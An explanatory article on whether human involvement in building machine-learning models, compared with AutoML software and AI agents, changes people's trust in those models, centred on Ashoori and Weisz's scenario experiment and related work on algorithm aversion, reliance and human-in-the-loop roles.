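# How human involvement in building a machine-learning model affects trust in it

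## How a model is built and how trust in it is measured

A machine-learning model is a computer program that makes predictions from patterns in past data rather than by following rules a programmer wrote. Courts, banks and employers have begun to use such models when deciding on prison sentences, mortgages and job applications. Building a model takes a long series of choices. Data scientists used to make nearly all of them, sometimes with advice from subject experts, but software can now make most of them.

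Since about 2019, psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on whether human involvement in building a model affects trust among the people who use it or live with its decisions. In some experiments, researchers tell participants who or what built a model and then measure how much they trust it. In others, participants help build the model. The results differ, partly because researchers mean different things by "building" and by "trust".

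### From patient records to a working model

In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) trained a small model to predict whether a patient has cardiovascular disease, for an experiment on how people take advice. Building the model involved most of the machine-learning pipeline, the series of steps from raw data to a working model.

The pipeline starts with collecting and labelling data. Kornowicz and Thommes used a public dataset of 70,000 patients, each already labelled as having disease or not. Someone else had decided which patients to include and what counted as disease. A cardiologist could make those decisions by reading each file, or a hospital's software could copy the diagnosis from billing codes, which is far cheaper but carries over any errors in the codes.

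The next step is to choose features, the measurements that the model may use. The model used six of the twelve available measurements: age, weight, body mass index, two blood pressure readings and cholesterol. The omitted measurements included smoking, blood glucose and physical activity, and a cardiologist might well object to omitting smoking. Experts choose features based on their knowledge of the disease or the medical literature, while software selects them from the data by several methods. A filter method scores each measurement using only the data, before any model is trained. A wrapper method trains the model on different sets of measurements and keeps the set that predicts best. An embedded method selects features during training, as the algorithm shrinks the weights of unhelpful measurements to zero.

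Next, somebody has to choose and tune an algorithm. The two researchers chose XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They tuned settings such as the number and depth of trees with a grid search, in which software tries one combination of settings after another. For each combination, the software split the training records into five parts, trained the model on four, checked the result on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had served as the check. Even this model, which two people built for their own study, was therefore partly the product of software. Many real models fall somewhere between "built by humans" and "built automatically".

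Kornowicz and Thommes tested the model on records they had set aside. It scored 0.74 in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sick patients it correctly identifies and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Guessing would score 0.5. Software can compute the figure, but a person, or a rule that a person wrote, has to decide whether 0.74 is good enough and whether missing a sick patient is worse than a false alarm. The researchers concede that their scores might be too low for practical use.

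Their model was never used in a clinic. If a hospital had deployed it, someone would have had to decide which doctors see the prediction, what level of risk triggers a warning, and when to retrain the model on newer patients. Software could retrain the model on a schedule.

### Automated machine learning

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software makes the middle choices in this pipeline. The user supplies a table of records, names the column to predict and picks a score to maximise. The software then trains many models with different features, algorithms and settings, and keeps the one with the best score. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) list free tools such as Auto-sklearn and TPOT, which help with single steps, and commercial products from Google, IBM and Microsoft that arguably cover the whole path from data to deployment.

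The older tools searched only the models, pipelines and settings that people had listed for them, as *AgentX* (2026) describes. They mostly did not create new features. According to *Memory-Augmented LLM-based Multi-Agent System for Automated Feature Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), most AutoML systems did little beyond basic preprocessing. A doctor who wanted to use the difference between two blood pressure readings as a feature would have had to add that column by hand.

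By late 2026, AI agents built on language models were rewriting training code, running experiments and using the results to decide what to try next. MLE-Bench tests agents on 75 real model-building competitions, with medal thresholds based on the human entrants' results (*MLEvolve*, 2026). Given 48 hours, *Pro² Agent* (2026) reached the medal standard in 57 of them. Agents have also begun to choose training data. In *AutoData* (2026), an agent built by Meng, Srikanth and colleagues found a rule overnight for selecting training text that beat the rules people had designed.

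### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most of this research uses the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions matter, because someone who can check every answer, or who loses nothing when the answer is wrong, has no need to trust.

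Reliance is behaviour, and Lee and See connect it to trust through a sequence taken from the psychology of attitudes: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. They write that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

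Trustworthiness is a property of the system and does not depend on anyone's opinion of it. The heart-disease model scores 0.74 on its test records whatever patients think of it. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They call it overtrust when it exceeds what the system can do and distrust when it falls short. As an example of overtrust, they cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. As an example of distrust, they cite operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

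A recent experiment shows how all three notions differ. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer science and logic questions and then discuss some of them with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in four conversations in a row, and the students saw the right answer after each one. They rated the assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. In a fifth conversation, it argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had felt unsure about. Although the assistant had earned no trust and received little, it persuaded students 61% of the time. Their own uncertainty probably explains much of this, since in a later experiment, with questions people felt confident about, an assistant with an equally bad record persuaded them only 21% of the time.

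The gap can also run the other way. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts but seldom consulted them for fear of looking incompetent, and they used AI systems a lot but doubted them.

Trust ratings are still somewhat useful for predicting behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that questionnaire scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the advice. If people say they trust one kind of model more, that is therefore weak evidence that they will use it more.

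Even a good measure of reliance doesn't show whether the person was right to rely. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use "appropriate reliance" only for cases where people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Out of 729 search results, they found only 22 studies that met their criteria for measuring it. Kornowicz and Thommes say that they do not examine whether reliance is appropriate.

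### Scenario studies and judge-advisor experiments

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of study. In one kind, the scenario study, people read a description of a system and rate it. For *In AI We Trust?*, Ashoori and Weisz (2019) wrote short texts about an AI model that helps to plan meals or to set a prison sentence. Each text covered seven factors, including who makes the final decision, whether anyone can inspect the model's reasoning, and who trained it. In half of the texts, "a team of data scientists" trained the model; in the other half, it was built automatically, without human intervention. Each factor had two versions, which made 128 different texts. The researchers collected 640 ratings from 320 people, who rated statements such as "This decision-making process is trustworthy" on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

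The method is inexpensive and isolates the effect of one sentence at a time. However, it measures attitudes to a system that does not exist, and it fits poorly with the borrowed definition of trust, because a reader who rates an imaginary sentencing system is not vulnerable to it. A "trustworthiness" score from such a study measures only how trustworthy readers rated the system.

A judge-advisor experiment records what people do. The participant, in the role of judge, makes a decision, receives advice and may then revise. In the heart-disease version a participant read a patient's measurements, answered "disease" or "no disease", and stated their confidence from 0 to 100. If the model disagreed, they saw its verdict and answered again. Every correct answer earned 20 pence, which is at least some vulnerability. With yes-or-no answers, the researcher counts how often people switch to the advice.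 With numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a doctor estimates a patient's risk at 40%, the model estimates 80%, and the doctor then revises the estimate to 50%. The doctor has moved 10 of the 40 percentage points toward the model's estimate, so the weight given to its advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted the model's estimate.

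*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved their judgements 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. This impression of quality was the only characteristic that independently predicted how much weight people gave advice overall; age, gender and culture made no difference. Since a few words about an advisor can go with a sizeable change in how far people follow the advice, words about who built a model might too.

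### How to read an effect size

Studies measure trust on different scales, so researchers convert their results to common units. One is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate a model 4.6 out of 7 on average when they hear that doctors built it and 4.0 when they hear that software did, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Then *d* is 0.6/1.2, or 0.5. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

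The other unit, partial eta squared, suits studies that vary several things at once, as Ashoori and Weisz did. It is a share of variation:

partial eta squared = variation due to the factor / (variation due to the factor + unexplained variation)

A partial eta squared of 0.06 for "who trained the model" would mean that this factor accounts for 6% of the variation in ratings that the study's other factors don't explain. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) gives the customary benchmarks for small, medium and large effects as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for *d*, and 0.01, 0.06 and 0.14 for eta squared. With two large groups of equal size, the two sets of benchmarks match, so a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an eta squared of about 0.06.

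Lakens warns against relying on these labels. A treatment that reliably lowered suicide rates with a *d* of only 0.1 would matter a great deal. Partial eta squared also depends on the design of the study. In his example, two films get average ratings one point apart. For the same ratings, the value is 0.26 if different people rated each film and 0.71 if the same ten people rated both. Comparing partial eta squared across studies with different designs can therefore be badly misleading.

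### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even when it performs better than the alternative. In the standard reference, a 2015 article, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. In 2019, Logg and colleagues published evidence for the opposite, a preference for algorithmic over human judgment, under the title "Algorithm appreciation". Many later studies have reported similar results on each side.

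*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and six colleagues, examines when people are averse to AI and when they appreciate it. It covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated whether AI seemed more capable than people at each decision, and whether the decision seemed to call for personal treatment. People preferred AI when it seemed more capable and the task seemed impersonal (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts and the dating of paintings as examples of tasks where people prefer AI. For skin cancer diagnosis, people prefer a doctor even where AI is at least as accurate, because they want their own case considered. They would presumably also prefer a doctor to a heart-disease model.

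The meta-analysis uses "aversion" for any preference for humans, even when AI seems worse at the task and avoiding it is sensible. In the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, with eight outliers removed, people still showed aversion (−0.43) on tasks where AI seemed more capable but personal treatment mattered, so competence alone does not make people prefer AI. The preference for AI on impersonal tasks where it seems more capable is less certain. Its average stays at 0.27, but 80% of comparable studies should fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so a new study could easily find a mild preference for humans. Appreciation was also stronger in what people said than in what they did.

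The newest studies in the collection date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot built on a large language model. In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, which used questions about physics, probability and logic, AI advisors persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisors 65%. This result fits the framework, which predicts that people prefer AI for such impersonal tasks. It also suggests that the number of tasks at which AI seems more capable may have grown considerably since 2022.

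All these comparisons are between a machine and a person. A model trained by data scientists and a model trained by software are both machines, so someone who dislikes taking advice from algorithms could dislike both equally.

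## Which people count as involved

Whether people dislike both equally depends on which differences between algorithms matter to them. *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2020) classifies those differences in a review of 29 publications with 84 experiments. It lists four characteristics of an algorithm that influence aversion: agency, performance, perceived capabilities and human involvement. It adds two characteristics of the human alternative, expertise and social distance from the user.

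Agency is whether a system advises or acts. bidt's *algorithm aversion*, an explainer from a Bavarian research institute, contrasts programs that support a doctor's diagnosis with programs that perform triage on their own. It cites the review for the claim that more autonomy can increase aversion. Performance is how well the algorithm does its task, as measured by the heart-disease model's score of 0.74, for example. Perceived capabilities are what people believe an algorithm can do. A patient who thinks no program could make sense of their unusual case is judging capabilities, regardless of the program's score.

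In principle, human involvement can vary while the other three factors stay fixed. For example, two models could have the same score, give advice only, and differ solely in who chose their inputs. This is harder to arrange in an experiment, because someone who reads that cardiologists helped build a model may conclude that it is more accurate. Any extra trust would then come from perceived capabilities rather than from a liking for human involvement itself.

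According to Kornowicz and Thommes, the review distinguishes between taking part in developing and training an algorithm, which users usually don't control, and having options in how to apply its recommendations. Involvement also differs by whether the person is the later end user or a developer, such as a data scientist. End users normally become involved only when there is advice to accept or ignore, but they can also help with development, for example by choosing the algorithm that will be trained to advise them. Kornowicz and Thommes wrote in 2024 that research had paid little attention to involvement in development.

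The review defines aversion as a biased assessment of an algorithm compared with a human. *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making* (Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl, 2024) defines it more simply as a preference for humans over algorithms. Neither definition covers a preference for a model built by doctors over one built by software, so testing for that preference requires separate experiments.

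### Building a model and deciding with it

The phrase "human in the loop" covers involvement both in developing a model and in making decisions with it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe two people to whom computer scientists apply the phrase. One is an annotator who repeatedly labels the examples a learning system is least certain about (active learning). The other is a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The annotator decides no individual case but influences every later prediction, whereas the manager's decisions leave the model unchanged.

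*Humanwashing* (2026) locates the real loop in learning, where people give feedback, the machine improves, and people give more feedback. It treats this process as an extension of training. A deployed decision system usually just applies what it learned earlier, so on that view the annotator is in a loop, but the manager who receives the system's output is not.

In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) distinguish systems by who is in control. They reserve "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI makes the decision and people guide it, such as a video recommender that takes corrections from people but still picks what to show. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person makes the decision and the AI assists. In their example, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury and the AI points out that the patient has diabetes.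 The physician can change the prescription or answer that relieving the patient's acute pain comes first. Without the AI, the physician would still be treating the patient. An earlier version of the idea is "algorithm in the loop". According to *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), Green and colleagues set the standard that people in such systems should predict more accurately with the algorithm than without it.

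Natarajan and colleagues argue that when the AI decides, the credibility of the people who taught it is crucial to trust, since their biases and mistakes pass into its decisions. When a person decides, it matters more that they can see how the AI reached its suggestion. So a patient whose scan goes to an AI alone has a better reason to ask who trained it than a patient whose doctor reads the scan too.

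Defining involvement by control still leaves open when it happens. Natarajan and colleagues count people who label training data as humans in the loop, and also factory inspectors who confirm an AI's corrections after it has found a defect. The labellers work before the model is finished, and the inspectors work afterwards. If an experiment found that people trust systems with a "human in the loop" in this sense, the result would not show which kind of involvement led to the trust.

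People can also be involved in different ways at the moment of decision. Baum and Laux reserve "in the loop" for a person without whom the system produces no decision, whom they call a "gate". A person "on the loop" is a "switch", who can stop or change a decision that would otherwise go through. Baum and Laux warn that someone who must click "approve" on every decision may do so without thinking. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto may offer more protection.

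How a model is built doesn't determine how it is used. Software could build a sentencing model without any legal expert, and a judge could still make every decision. Or a panel of judges could design a model that then ran unattended. Ashoori and Weisz varied the trainer and the decision-maker separately in their texts.

### Where people enter the pipeline

*Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) divides the pipeline into three stages and lists who contributes to each. In data preparation, domain experts, managers of the source data and crowd workers (people who do small tasks online) label, clean and link records. AI engineers join in to construct features and train the model. Wang and colleagues list only AI engineers and domain experts for assessment and explanation, although they say that end users belong in evaluation too.

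Crowd workers can do more than label data. In Flock, a system that Wang and colleagues describe, workers read a description of what the model should predict and suggest features, and software then sets the weight of each feature. This combination worked better than machine learning alone. In another project, players of an online game uncovered small circles of a photograph to tell one woodpecker species from another. Their choices showed which parts of the bird the software should use.

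In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers on machine-learning systems to see what experts did. In 84 instances, experts supplied data for training or testing, or provided information on established facts and procedures. They gave input on goals and design in only 22. Only 4 instances involved choosing a model's variables, and only 4 involved helping to formulate the problem, which means deciding what the algorithm should predict and how people should use it. Just 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase.

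It was often unclear who the experts were. Fifty-one papers gave no explicit definition of an expert, and Díaz and Smith could not even infer one for 29 papers. In one paper, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate.

Díaz and Smith searched only for papers with terms such as "domain expert" in the title, so their figures cover only part of published research and don't show what companies do. But one would expect papers with such titles to involve experts more deeply than most. Going by this sample, doctors who helped to build a model are more likely to have labelled records or answered questions than to have decided how it should work, although readers may assume they did the latter.

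### Five roles

A split between end users and developers leaves no place for the doctor who labels scans or for the crowd worker. It also has no place for a step that software carries out alone. Five roles cover these cases:

| Role | What the person decides | What the person knows | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data, algorithm and settings; whether the test score is good enough | Machine learning, perhaps little about the subject | Whether the model works as described |
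| Domain expert | Which measurements matter, what counts as a case, whether predictions make sense | The subject, perhaps nothing about machine learning | The soundness of that advice |
| Data labeller | The label on each record, within categories that someone else set | The instructions, sometimes the subject | Care and honesty in labelling |
| End user | Whether to follow a prediction; sometimes a setting or a correction | The case at hand | The decision made with the model's help |
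| Nobody | Nothing; software settles the step | Nothing | Nothing; responsibility falls on whoever ran the software |

Each role belongs to a step in the pipeline, and one person may fill several roles. A cardiologist who marks a thousand scans as "disease" or "no disease" has an expert's knowledge but does a labeller's job. The term "expert involvement" describes her knowledge accurately, but it is misleading about what she decides, because she chooses the labels and has no say in whether the hospital should be predicting this disease at all.

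The last column describes what each person could fairly be blamed for, which doesn't closely match how the law assigns responsibility. Baum and Laux take two legal roles from the EU's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. Both are usually organisations, and neither definition covers a labeller in another country. A hospital that puts a system into service is still a provider if it had somebody else develop it. Responsibility therefore remains when a step no longer involves human work, which is one reason "nobody" can describe who did the step but should never be used to answer a complaint.

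### Hard cases

Baum and Laux devised their test for systems in operation. If it also applies to building models, a data scientist who loads a table of patients into an AutoML tool and presses "run" is a gate, because there would be no model without her. That seems too weak a standard for counting her as a developer, since whoever pays the electricity bill is also necessary. A stricter test is whether the model would have come out differently if she had judged differently. If she decided which patients to include, defined the disease, picked the score to maximise and would have rejected a poor result, she passes this test at each of those steps, even though nobody chose the algorithm. She fails it if a colleague gave her the table and the target and she only ran the tool and accepted whatever came out.

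Two studies from 2021 suggest that people rarely built a model with just a click. *Fits and Starts* reports that no AutoML product could then handle all of the work in data science, and that workers, including the non-specialists companies call "citizen data scientists", were improvising ways to fit the tools into their jobs. *The future of human-AI collaboration* found that people were still heavily involved in creating training data, debugging models and interpreting the results. AI agents have since taken over some of this work.

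The cardiologist who picks the features but writes no code easily passes the stricter test, because the hospital gets a different model if she adds smoking and drops cholesterol. Díaz and Smith would class her as a designer, a role that experts filled only 4 times in their sample. Natarajan and colleagues count feature selection among the typical ways experts advise a model that learns from labelled examples. She is responsible for the list of features, but training may remove some of them. If she picks ten measurements and the algorithm shrinks the weights of four to zero, somebody could still advertise the result as a model with expert-selected features, even though software made the final selection from her list.

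A user whose corrections are used to retrain the model is harder to classify. Suppose a doctor changes the model's verdict from "no disease" to "disease", and the hospital adds the corrected record to its training data. She has acted as an end user by overriding the verdict and as a labeller by supplying the record. Baum and Laux similarly distinguish intervening before a decision takes effect, which changes that decision, from reviewing decisions later, which can only change future ones. If the hospital never uses her correction for training, she had no part in development, and she may have no way of knowing whether it was used.

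Even if the hospital uses a doctor's correction, one record among 70,000 will hardly change the model. The corrections of all its doctors together might change it a good deal. By the stricter test, the doctors as a group helped to build the model, but almost no single doctor did. Their corrections may also be less independent of the model than they look. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician whose long use of a warning system has reshaped their sense of which patients are in danger. Such a clinician's corrections partly reflect the system's earlier warnings.

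The next case is an AI agent that builds a model from one sentence of instruction, such as "predict which of our patients have heart disease". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways to measure an agent's autonomy: by its performance on tasks, by its own role and by the user's role. The user's role is the most informative here. At the lowest level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the user is an operator who is always in charge, and the agent helps on request. *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) traces the human role from doing the work, through supervising it, to disengagement. On the 0-to-5 scale in *Data Agents* (2026), a level 3 agent builds data pipelines under human supervision, and a level 4 agent needs neither supervision nor explicit instructions. If nobody supervises the agent in this example, it falls between levels 3 and 4.

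The person who typed the sentence chose what to predict, which is a real decision, and Díaz and Smith found experts making that kind of decision only 4 times. But the sentence leaves a lot open, including what counts as heart disease and whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm. The agent will decide these things, and the person may never learn that there was anything to decide. She is best described as an end user who commissioned a model. If she had written a page that defined the disease and set a limit on missed cases, she would have been acting as a domain expert, even if she used the same agent and still wrote no code. The agents that win medals in model-building competitions start from something closer to that page, since the organisers supply the data, the target and the scoring rule.

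The engineers who designed the AutoML tool don't count as developers of the heart-disease model, even though they wrote the list of algorithms that the tool tries and the rules for choosing among them. If they did count, no model could ever fall under "nobody", and there would be nothing left to compare. Baum and Laux face a related problem when they separate setting limits for a system in advance from ordinary design, since every design choice constrains what a system does later. Part of their answer is that the limits must concern a specific context of use rather than the system's behaviour in general. The same condition works here. The engineers never saw the patients and made no choice with heart disease in mind, so they are developers of the tool, and responsible for its bugs, but not developers of the model.

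### Degrees of automation and the label "fully automated"

The distinction between building a model and deciding with it works in all of these cases if it is applied to actions rather than people, since the doctor whose corrections retrain the model does both. The distinction between end users and developers works less well. It leaves out the cardiologist, who is neither if she never uses the model, and it does little to classify the client who gives the agent a one-sentence request.

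*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (2020) ranks systems by how much they automate, up to level 6, at which software does everything from formulating the task to summarising the results and recommending what to do. The paper cautions that its levels have "no absolute meaning" and only put systems in order. Automation can also vary a lot within a single level, because a tool may tune settings without any help but leave all the data cleaning to people. "Fully automated" can be accurate for one step, such as the grid search that tuned the heart-disease model, which needed nobody while it ran. It is accurate for a whole pipeline only if nobody chose the data, the target or the standard for success with that model in mind, and in most real projects somebody did.

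Because of product names, model building is described as fully automated more often than it is. *Assessing the Use of AutoML for Data-Driven Software Engineering* (2023) calls AutoML "a misnomer" and recommends that toolmakers avoid names such as "autopilot" and "driverless". It argued this partly because full automation had so far proved infeasible, a reason that agents have since weakened. The objection still stands, because a name covers the whole product and doesn't show which steps people carried out. Research on agents has encouraged the same all-or-nothing view. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) found that evaluations concentrate on assistants that only help or agents that work alone, and pass over the levels in between.

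A record of who did what would be more useful than a label. *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021) recommends that AutoML systems log each action, so that a data scientist can see what the tool and the domain expert did at an earlier stage, and why. Participants in trust experiments get no such log. Some of Ashoori and Weisz's participants read that a sentencing model was built without human intervention, and had to guess who collected the court records and who decided what the model should predict. Some may have assumed that a machine did everything, and others that a data scientist started the process.

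## Models trained by data scientists compared with models trained automatically

In an experiment by Ashoori and Weisz, participants trusted the process a little less when software alone had trained the model, regardless of what they guessed. This seems to be the only experiment so far that compares the two kinds of training directly, so the evidence depends heavily on its methods.

### What participants read and rated

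After introducing the prison sentence or meal plan, each text made six statements, one for each of the other factors. The statement about the trainer described the AI model as either "created by a team of data scientists" or "built automatically, without human intervention", in both cases from historical data. The statement about the decider specified whether the AI decided alone or helped a judge or chef. The other four covered whether people can examine the model and whether information will be available on how it was trained and tested, what it recommended for other people, and how confident it is.

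Ashoori and Weisz recruited 362 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid each $1.25. Everyone read one prison text and one meal text in random order, and answered two questions about the details of each. The researchers discarded the responses of 42 people who got fewer than three of the four answers right, and had others rate those texts instead. This left 320 people and five ratings for each of the 128 texts. Some of the 320 had still missed one question. Anyone who skimmed past the line about the trainer was unlikely to react to it, so the effect on attentive readers may be slightly larger than the measured one.

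Participants rated the whole decision-making process, not the model alone. The trustworthiness score combines responses to four statements: that the process is trustworthy, that it will produce a fair outcome, that the participant would change something about it, and that the decision maker needs more information about how the model was trained and tested. Agreeing with either of the last two lowers the score. Three other scores cover reliability (whether the process gives consistent results), technical competence (whether using AI is appropriate and the model works correctly) and personal attachment (whether people like the process and feel confident in it). The researchers dropped a fifth score, for understandability, because answers to its two statements were only weakly correlated.

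### How much the trainer mattered

Participants rated the model's trustworthiness at an average of 2.3 out of 4 when data scientists had trained it and 2.1 when software had (partial eta squared, ηp² = 0.02). The gap was widest for technical competence, which averaged 2.6 and 2.3 (ηp² = 0.05). Personal attachment averaged 2.3 and 2.1 (ηp² = 0.02). Reliability averaged 2.6 for both, with no significant difference, probably because people expect any program to treat the same case the same way, whoever trained it. Participants rated the process as slightly more reliable when the AI decided alone (2.7) than when a person did (2.5).

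Individual ratings of trustworthiness had a standard deviation of about 0.72, so the 0.2-point gap between the trainers is 0.28 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, there is a 58% chance that a random person who read about data scientists would give a higher rating than a random person who read about automatic training. For technical competence, the standard deviation was 0.82, so the 0.3-point gap is 0.37 standard deviations and the chance is 60%. Average rated trustworthiness was below 2.5, the midpoint between "disagree" and "agree", for both trainers, so people leaned towards distrust on average even when data scientists had trained the model.

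Any effect on what people do would presumably be smaller. In the language-model study where trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following advice, a difference of 0.28 standard deviations in trust would go with a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations in reliance (0.28 × 0.425). Nobody knows whether the same correlation holds for sentencing or meal plans.

Out of the seven factors, the trainer ranked fourth in its effect on rated trustworthiness:

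| Factor | Higher-rated version | Lower-rated version | Average ratings | Gap in standard deviations | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information about training and testing | Available | Not available | 2.4 and 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Stakes | Meal plan | Prison sentence | 2.4 and 2.0 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Interpretability | People can examine the model | Black box | 2.4 and 2.1 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
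| Trainer | Team of data scientists | Automatic | 2.3 and 2.1 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Recommendations for other people | Available | Not available | 2.3 and 2.2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Model's confidence | Available | Not available | 2.3 and 2.2 | 0.14 (not significant) | Below 0.01 |
| Decider | Person with AI's help | AI alone | 2.3 and 2.2 | 0.14 (not significant) | Below 0.01 |

The gaps are rough because the published averages are rounded to one decimal place, so a gap of 0.2 could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The significance tests allow a finer comparison. Their statistic, *F*, divides the variation due to a factor by the unexplained variation. When each version of a factor appears in half of the texts, *F* grows with the square of the gap. *F* was 66.4 for information about training and testing and 9.8 for the trainer. The square root of 66.4/9.8 is 2.6, so the information probably mattered about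 two and a half times as much as the trainer, rather than twice.

Part of that lead comes from the questionnaire. One of the four statements behind the trustworthiness score is that the decision maker needs more information about training and testing, and someone who has just read that this information will be available has an obvious reason to disagree. But the information had an equally large effect on technical competence and personal attachment (0.11 for each), and neither score includes such a statement, so most of the effect seems real.

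The "information" included no accuracy figure or description of the data. Participants read only that such details "will be made available", and this promise raised trust more than a team of data scientists did. Transparency about how a model was built also seems to raise trust among professionals, since Drozdal and colleagues found higher trust in an AutoML system that displayed its input data and feature engineering.

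### Is one human "somewhere" enough?

Who trained the model mattered more when the AI made the decision alone. In those texts, training by data scientists raised ratings of trustworthiness, technical competence and personal attachment by 0.2 to 0.4 points. When a judge or chef had the final say, it raised competence ratings by only 0.15 points and made no difference to the other two ratings. Ashoori and Weisz conclude that trust requires a human "somewhere" in the process, either training the model or making the decision.

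The idea is plausible, but the statistical support for it is weak. The interaction accounts for less than 1% of the variation in each score. The *p*-values, which give the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real interaction, were 0.05 for trustworthiness, 0.04 for competence and 0.05 for attachment. The researchers tested all 21 pairs of the seven factors, and even if none of the interactions were real, about one *p*-value below 0.05 would be expected. Finding the same interaction in three scores strengthens the evidence only a little, because the same people rated the same texts and the statements overlap a lot ("this decision-making process is trustworthy" and "I am confident in this decision-making process"). A fluke in one score would probably appear in the others too.

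The finding of "no difference" when a human decides is also somewhat uncertain. Each combination of trainer and decider received 160 ratings, so the margin of error on the difference between two combinations is roughly 0.16 points. If human training still added 0.1 points when a judge made the decision, the study would probably not have detected it.

The published averages provide another test of whether one human is enough. If so, three of the four combinations of trainer and decider could score 2.3, with only the combination without any human scoring 1.9. Human-trained models would then average 2.3 and automatically trained ones 2.1, as in the actual results. But processes with a human decider would also average 2.3 and those with an AI decider 2.1, so who decides should matter exactly as much as who trains.

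The "somewhere" idea roughly fits the results for personal attachment, where the trainer and the decider each made a difference of 0.2 points. For rated trustworthiness, the decider made a difference of only 0.1 points, but chance could explain the shortfall. The idea fits the ratings of technical competence badly. The trainer changed those ratings by 0.3 points and the decider by only 0.1, and human training still raised them when a person had the final say. This makes sense because a judge can reject a bad recommendation but can't repair the model that produced it. So the "somewhere" idea may describe how much people like a process, but not how competent they think it is.

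A rival explanation is that people may want more reassurance when nobody will check the AI's decision. A team of data scientists may be only one source of it, along with non-human ones such as a confidence figure. When the AI decided alone, ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points if its confidence would be available, but that information hardly mattered when a human decided. This interaction was as small as the other one, though its *p*-values were somewhat lower.

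People do sometimes reason as Ashoori and Weisz suggest. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (2024) describes a "human favoritism rationale" in people's written explanations of which systems they trust. Under this rationale, a system is more trustworthy if any human creates or evaluates its output, and less so if, for example, it automatically processes data from across the internet. These explanations can't show that the rationale produced the pattern in the 2019 ratings, and they concern a system's data and output more than the training of its model.

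### Why participants trusted or distrusted data scientists

Ashoori and Weisz also asked people to explain their ratings. In these comments, participants generally preferred models from data scientists. One objected that "the system trained itself", and another wrote, "I would trust it more if a person built it." Both wanted a human involved, but a third cared about competence and trusted the data scientists "to know what they're doing".

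One participant approved of a model because scientists had created it and it was based on "actual science data", although the automatically trained models used the same kind of historical records. The job title seems to have improved the participant's opinion of the data as well as of the people, and inferences like this make the trainer effect hard to interpret.

Other participants worried about the data scientists. One thought they might be well-meaning but could "make errors because they are human". Another feared that they could train the AI to do something "entirely unfair" and that nobody could tell without access to information. The second concern is as much about secrecy as about people, which may help explain why information about training had a larger effect than the trainer's identity. A record of what the data scientists did would be more useful to someone who suspects them than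 knowing that they are professionals.

Several participants expected an AI to be fairer than a judge because it has no emotions or personal prejudices. In the comments that Ashoori and Weisz quote, participants apply this argument only to the decision, though it could also favour automatic training, since software has no intentions that could distort a model. Some participants pointed out that a model trained on past sentences would repeat past discrimination. That problem affects both kinds of training, although a data scientist could notice it and try to correct it. The researchers don't report how many people gave each reason, so the comments show the range of opinion but not how common each view was.

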